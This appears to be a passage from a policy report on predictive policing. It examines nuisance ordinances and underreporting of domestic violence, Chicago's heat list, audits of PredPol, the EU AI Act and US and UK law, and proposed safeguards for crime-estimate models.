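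Some cities exempt domestic violence from nuisance ordinances, but the exemption works only if police label the call correctly. In an example from Golestani, a neighbor reported that a man was beating a woman, but the police log described it as "boy/girl trouble," and the landlord received a nuisance citation.

Golestani used victimization survey data from 40 metropolitan areas from 1979 to 2004 to compare reporting before and after cities adopted ordinances. Victims of assault at home became 13% less likely to report it, and renters were particularly affected. Reporting did not change for crimes unconnected with a property, which supports the explanation that victims feared losing their homes. The ordinances had no detectable effect on how many people became victims. In California, they reduced domestic violence calls by about 12%. The survey results suggest that calls fell because victims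 reported less, rather than because there was less violence.

Fear of eviction is realistic. *Do Nuisance Ordinances Increase Eviction Risk?* (Kroeger and La Mattina, 2020) estimates that ordinances triggered by criminal activity raised eviction filings by about 16% and court-ordered evictions by 14%.

The evidence on deaths is contradictory. Golestani found that homicides by intimate partners rose after cities adopted nuisance ordinances. Kroeger and La Mattina (2024), in *Nuisance Ordinances and Domestic Violence*, studied 167 Ohio cities from 2000 to 2016 and found that these homicides fell, mainly in cities with many renters. They suggest that the ordinances may deter abusers or break up dangerous relationships. They also argue that most of the ordinances in Golestani's study target noise, litter and parties, whereas Golestani says that most cover offenses such as assault. The two studies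 may therefore have measured the effects of different laws. Underreporting could explain the fall in nonfatal domestic violence that the Ohio study also found in police data, but it cannot easily explain the fall in homicides, because police rarely miss them.

A city that looked only at its call records might conclude that its ordinance was working. Landlords could do further damage if they obtained a model that predicted which households would call repeatedly. According to Kroeger and La Mattina, landlords in Milwaukee already tried to keep likely victims of domestic violence out of their buildings.

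### Chicago's heat list

From 2012, Chicago police used a series of models to estimate each person's risk of shooting someone or being shot. The resulting Strategic Subject List became known as the "heat list". In late 2013, a police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old on the list with no record of violence, and warned him not to commit any more crimes.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) examined the last two versions of the risk model. Both used a person's history as a victim of shootings and serious assaults, along with arrests and other factors. But police scored only people they had arrested within the previous four years, so a gunshot victim with no arrests had no score, even though someone arrested for a minor offense could have one. By July 2018, 399,412 people had scores.

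Police used the scores to refer people to social services, but prosecutors sometimes received the scores too. People whom police warned because of their scores could face harsher charges if officers arrested them again. Many users also misunderstood the list. One district commander thought about 95% of the people on it were gang members or associates, but police data listed 16% as gang members. The department ended the program in November 2019.

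*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the 2013 pilot, which listed 426 people. People on the list were no less likely than similar people not on it to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggest that some officers may have used the list to find suspects. The pilot relied on records of who had been arrested together, so the evaluation does not show the effects of later versions, which added data about victims.

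Those later versions gave people with a recent arrest a reason not to report an assault, since the report could count toward their own risk score. Neither evaluation measured whether this kept anyone from calling the police.

### Audits of place-based systems

In the largest audit of place-based predictive policing, The Markup and Gizmodo analyzed 5.9 million predictions that PredPol made for 38 American agencies between 2018 and 2021. Predictions were more common in neighborhoods with more Black, Latino and low-income residents. A few neighborhoods had more than 11,000 predictions each, while many Whiter and richer ones went years without any.

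PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, called the data incomplete and erroneous. He said the forecasts followed crimes that victims reported and helped protect the neighborhoods most at risk. Police in Decatur, Georgia, said the software helped them use patrols efficiently, but Elgin's deputy chief compared it to "policing bias-by-proxy." In *Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims (Unlocked)*, the journalist Singal (2022) called the audit's presentation misleading.

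The audit compared predictions with neighborhood demographics, so it cannot show whether patrols were out of proportion to actual crime. The Markup argues that unequal reporting biased the forecasts, citing survey data in which people earning $50,000 or more reported crimes 12% less often than those earning $25,000 or less. If both groups experienced equal crime, the poorer group would make about 14% more reports. Some gaps in predictions were much larger, such as 2,900 predictions over 29 months for a low-income housing complex in Elgin, compared with 154 for a mostly White area nearby. Software that selects only the highest-ranked places can amplify small differences in reports, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. More crime and more crimes discovered by police could both contribute.

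In 2018, PredPol's founders found that the algorithm would have targeted Black and Latino residents of Indianapolis up to 400% more than White residents. They also studied an adjusted version, which spread predictions more evenly but matched later crime reports less well. MacDonald said the company did not adopt the adjusted version because it would reduce protection for vulnerable neighborhoods. HunchLab's creator said his company evened out the number of predictions between neighborhoods. The better choice depends on where crimes actually happened.

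Heavy policing can harm residents whether or not software causes it. Brianna Hernandez's boyfriend was waiting at the Elgin complex to give her money for their children when police arrested him for trespassing and possessing a weapon. Hernandez later received an eviction notice, which she attributed to the arrest. Elgin requires leases to allow eviction when a tenant's guest is involved in crime. The arrest took place while a PredPol prediction was active, but the deputy chief said the software had not led to it.

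The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compared predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crimes that police recorded at the same place during the same shift. It excluded predictions for locations that officers had visited during the predicted shift, because the officers' presence might have deterred a crime.

| Type of crime | Predictions | Predictions that matched a crime | Recorded crimes | Crimes predicted |
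|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery and aggravated assault | 5,722 | 0.6% | 139 | 20 (14%) |
| Burglary | about 10,100 | 0.1% | 116 | 8 (7%) |
| All predicted types | 23,631 | under 0.5% | 336 | 34 (10%) |

The low success rate partly reflects how many predictions the software made. It issued 80 a day, while police recorded about one crime a day of the predicted types. Even if every crime had matched one prediction, only 1.4% of predictions would have been correct. The software predicted one in ten crimes, which is a more informative measure. The Markup judged this slightly better than throwing darts at a map, but did not compare the predictions with randomly chosen places.

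Counting unreported crimes could raise the success rate, but not by much. If police knew of only 40% of crimes and the software predicted the others equally well, about 1% of its predictions would have been correct. A Plainfield police captain said the department doubted the software's accuracy and stopped using it. The company, by then called Geolitica, did not respond to The Markup and planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which hired Geolitica's engineers, said it had not bought the prediction code.

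Amnesty International UK argues in *Automated Racism* (2025) that predictive systems rely on discriminatory data and lead police to target Black and other minority communities. It found such systems in at least 33 police forces, 32 of which had used predictions about places, according to Prolific North's *Amnesty accuses Greater Manchester Police of “supercharging racism” with tech*. The technology is therefore common in Britain, but these counts do not measure how much it changed where officers patrolled.

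## Legal limits and safeguards

Most laws on crime prediction protect people whom police might treat as suspects. A reporting model makes predictions about victims, and a corrected crime estimate describes a place, so both can fall outside rules that seem to cover them.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI and sets stricter requirements for others, which it calls high-risk. Article 5 bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on the person's traits and characteristics. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of police predicting terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already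 rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

The ban does not cover a reporting model, which predicts what a victim will do rather than whether anyone will offend. It does not normally cover a corrected crime estimate either. The Commission excludes forecasts of where crime will occur, even when police use them to assign patrols, because they do not assess a particular person. But if a system uses an area's score to predict whether a resident will offend, the Commission treats it as a prediction about a person. Police could therefore break the law by rating someone as dangerous mainly because a model assumes that the neighborhood has a lot of unreported crime. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the Commission's guidelines are not binding, so a court could interpret the ban differently.

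Annex III lists as high-risk the tools that police use to assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that this item covers only future crimes against particular people. It would clearly cover a tool that estimates how likely a woman's partner is to attack her again. A reporting model appears to fall outside this item because the crime has already happened. Another item covers profiling during the detection, investigation or prosecution of crime. That item would probably apply if police ran a reporting model on named victims to decide whose case to pursue. It would not apply to a charity that used the same model to plan its own outreach.

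Corrected crime estimates are also not on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems. In a draft on its website, the European Commission gives burglary forecasts for a neighborhood and criminality scores for areas as examples of systems that are not high-risk, provided they do not profile individuals. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* suggests that any crime prediction system outside the ban will be high-risk, but the Commission's draft contradicts this for forecasts about places. Police can therefore use such estimates without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements for data quality, human oversight and monitoring. Extra stops and searches affect everyone who lives in a selected area, although the reasoning for the exemption is that a map does not single anyone out.

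The ban has applied since February 2, 2025. The rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III will apply from December 2, 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law postponed them. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect six days before the original start date.

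### The United States

The United States has no federal law specifically on predictive policing, and the strictest rules are local. In June 2020 Santa Cruz, California, which had been one of the first cities to try PredPol, became the first American city to ban predictive policing. Its ordinance covers software that predicts information or trends about crime, including where crime happens and whom it affects. That probably includes a corrected crime estimate made for the police, and might include a reporting model. The city council can permit a system if it finds that scientific research shows the system protects civil rights and will not perpetuate bias. This would be hard to show for a corrected estimate, because nobody has compared one with a true count of crimes. The ordinance binds only the city, so a university or charity could still build either kind of model.

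Federal civil rights law offers little protection against forecasts biased by unequal reporting. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bars discrimination by race or national origin in programs that receive federal money, including many police departments. Since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, private individuals can sue under Title VI only over intentional discrimination, and a department that relies on biased records usually does not intend to discriminate. In December 2025, the Justice Department also repealed its Title VI rules against unintentional discrimination. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, but it does not bind city police.

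Victims' personal data has stronger legal protection than data about neighborhoods. Under the federal Violence Against Women Act, organizations that receive grants to help victims generally cannot release identifying information without the victim's consent. The California Values Act, a 2017 state law, limits the personal information police may share with immigration authorities, such as a home address that is not public. Neither law stops an agency from sharing a map of neighborhoods where few victims call the police, because the map does not identify anyone.

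### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the EU's ban. Under the Equality Act 2010, public bodies must consider how their policies affect people of different races and sexes, and other protected groups. This duty applies to both patrol maps and predictions about victims. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition without properly checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. The duty requires police to investigate bias, but it does not determine what they then decide.

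The Data Protection Act 2018 applies when police process information about identifiable people. This includes predictions about a named victim and the victims' records used to produce a neighborhood estimate. The Act usually does not cover the finished estimate, which contains no names.

The UK government plans to have a map operating by 2030 that shows where crime is concentrated across England and Wales. It committed an initial £4 million and set an April 2026 deadline for prototypes. The map will combine data from police, councils and social services, according to Biometric Update's *UK govt building on live facial recognition, announces predictive policing prototype*. Records from outside the police might reveal unreported crimes, but sharing them could expose people who asked a council for help. PoliceAI, a national center for developing and testing police AI, opened in June 2026 with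 £75 million over three years, according to *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026).

The civil liberties organization Liberty wants binding rules as police use of AI expands. Its *Demand Limits on Police AI* calls for independent testing before any system is used, limits on the data police can feed into it, records that outsiders can audit, and a regulator to enforce these standards. It asks for a ban only on systems found to be unsafe or discriminatory. Liberty also wants anyone affected by an AI-assisted decision to be told about it and be able to challenge it. That right would help a victim whose case police dropped because of a prediction, but residents would find it harder to challenge a patrol map because they rarely know which decision brought officers to their street.

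### What police and community representatives accepted

*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-day workshop in the UK with 15 people from the police, 11 community representatives and 4 academics. Mixed groups rated 13 uses of AI as low, medium or unacceptable risk, paying particular attention to racial bias. The table shows five of the uses. Some groups ran out of time or left the rating blank, so the totals differ.

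| Use of AI | Groups rating it medium risk | Groups rating it unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Hot spot mapping | 3 | 0 |
| Live facial recognition | 3 | 0 |
| Predicting who will become a victim | 3 | 2 |
| Advising whether to continue an investigation | 2 | 3 |
| Predicting who will reoffend | 0 | 4 |

The abstract describes the last three uses as rejected outright, but the last is the only one the groups agreed to reject. A medium rating meant police should use the tool only in a specific context and with rigorous checks. For hot spot maps, participants objected to relying on arrest data and to treating more arrests as a goal. They pointed out that unreported crime biases the records and worried about feedback loops. They were more hopeful about maps that drew on wider data and helped several agencies plan together.

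Workshop groups that accepted tools for predicting victimization wanted officers to treat a prediction as one factor among several and to remain accountable for the decision. They also wanted survivors to help choose the questions. Some participants feared that a model would learn to treat Black women as less vulnerable. Nobody rated a reporting model or a corrected crime estimate, so these conditions are only a guide to what participants might have said about either.

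The organizers recruited mainly through a national police program on racial equality, and most of the community representatives already worked with police institutions. Jorgensen and colleagues warn that people who reject such cooperation were absent, including some from the communities that policing has harmed most. They say that citing the study as community support for any technology would be a misuse of it. They also caution against applying the ratings in countries where officers routinely carry guns.

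### Matching safeguards to failures

The laws leave most decisions about neighborhood estimates to police and city governments, which could adopt safeguards of their own. The table lists seven safeguards and the failure each one addresses.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Label incidents as reported or discovered | Patrols inflate later forecasts | Misses changes in willingness to report |
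| Publish uncertainty | Police treat rough estimates as exact | Officers may ignore it |
| Repeat local surveys | Reporting rates go out of date | High cost |
| Keep support data from enforcement | Asking for help exposes victims to police or immigration officers | Maps without names can still guide enforcement |
| Test against a no-model baseline | Police adopt a tool that does no good | Recorded crime is a misleading measure of success |
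| Give residents a veto | Police impose patrols that residents do not want | Hard to decide who speaks for residents |
| Set an end date | A failed tool stays in use | Renewal can become routine |

Labels are probably the easiest of these to introduce, since a dispatcher or officer can add one when recording an incident. Analysts can then give discovered incidents less weight, which weakens the feedback loop.

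Surveys are far more expensive. Suppose a city wants to know each district's reporting rate to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. If 14% of residents have been victims and 20% of victims report, the city would have to interview nearly 1,800 residents in every district to reach about 250 victims. For Bogotá's 19 districts, that comes to about 33,000 interviews, more than three times as many as in each round of the existing survey. The city could combine several rounds instead, but it would be slower to notice a change in reporting.

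Publishing uncertainty ranges takes little extra work once a survey exists. If the reporting rates for districts A and B each came from 65 victims, sampling error alone would give ranges of about 70 to 195 crimes for A and 50 to 80 for B. A map that showed only the estimates of 100 and 60 would hide the possibility that B has more crime than A. These ranges may help outside reviewers more than officers, because the Colombian captains struggled to use even exact reporting rates.

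Support services can share some data with police without opening all their records to enforcement. Jorgensen and colleagues note that police, hospital and ambulance data together can reveal lasting hot spots of violence. A hospital could give police the number and approximate location of assaults without naming patients. The data-sharing agreement should also restrict how police use the data and whom they share it with.

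To test the corrected estimates against a no-model baseline, the city would randomly assign some areas to patrols guided by the estimates and others to patrols guided by a count of last year's reports or by officers' own plans. It would measure the results with a victimization survey rather than recorded crime. A similar test could compare outreach guided by the estimates with spreading the same budget evenly across all districts.

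A veto gives residents more power than a workshop whose conclusions police can ignore. But the meetings in Medellín suggest that if residents exercise the veto at public meetings, most of those taking part will be people who already trust the police. A private vote among randomly chosen residents would be more representative. A majority could still approve unfair searches, so the veto should add to legal limits on searches rather than replace them.

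An end date forces police to show that a tool works if they want to keep it. Chicago kept its heat list for more than three years after the discouraging evaluation of the pilot. The program would probably have ended sooner if it had been limited to two years and renewable only with new evidence.

### Prohibition or regulated use

One argument for prohibiting corrected estimates in policing is that no regulator can check them without a true count of crimes. Approval would depend on the developer's assumptions about reporting. Police could also find new uses for the estimates after approval, as Chicago's police and prosecutors did with risk scores.

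The best argument against banning prediction software is that police would still predict crime without it. Commanders would send patrols where they remember trouble or where reports are highest, with much of the same bias and often without a record that outsiders could examine. In the Los Angeles trial, the algorithm's maps did not detectably change the racial makeup of arrests, so a ban there might have changed little. Supporters of a ban can answer that software spreads one mistake across a whole city and makes it look objective.

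One argument for regulating the estimates rather than banning them is that a ban would remove one way to notice victims who never call the police. Regulation could allow the estimates while requiring surveys and tests that might expose their errors.

Opponents can reply that police often avoid such conditions. Jorgensen and colleagues report that the UK has a standard for publishing how public bodies use algorithms, but police forces do not have to follow it, and only two records from police had appeared by 2025. A city that cannot afford local surveys may drop them and keep using the map. A law could prevent this by allowing cities to use the map only if they also run the surveys, but many cities might then be unable to use one.

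Banning only particular uses would avoid some of these problems. Lawmakers could bar police from using reporting models to judge individual victims or residents, which would disrupt little police work because there is no known police use of this kind. They could still allow independent organizations to use neighborhood estimates for outreach, with strict protection for victims' data. Whether to allow the models to guide patrols is harder to settle. Supporters of regulation could accept a short trial with local surveys and a veto for residents, but some opponents would object to any experiment on neighborhoods where residents already fear the police.
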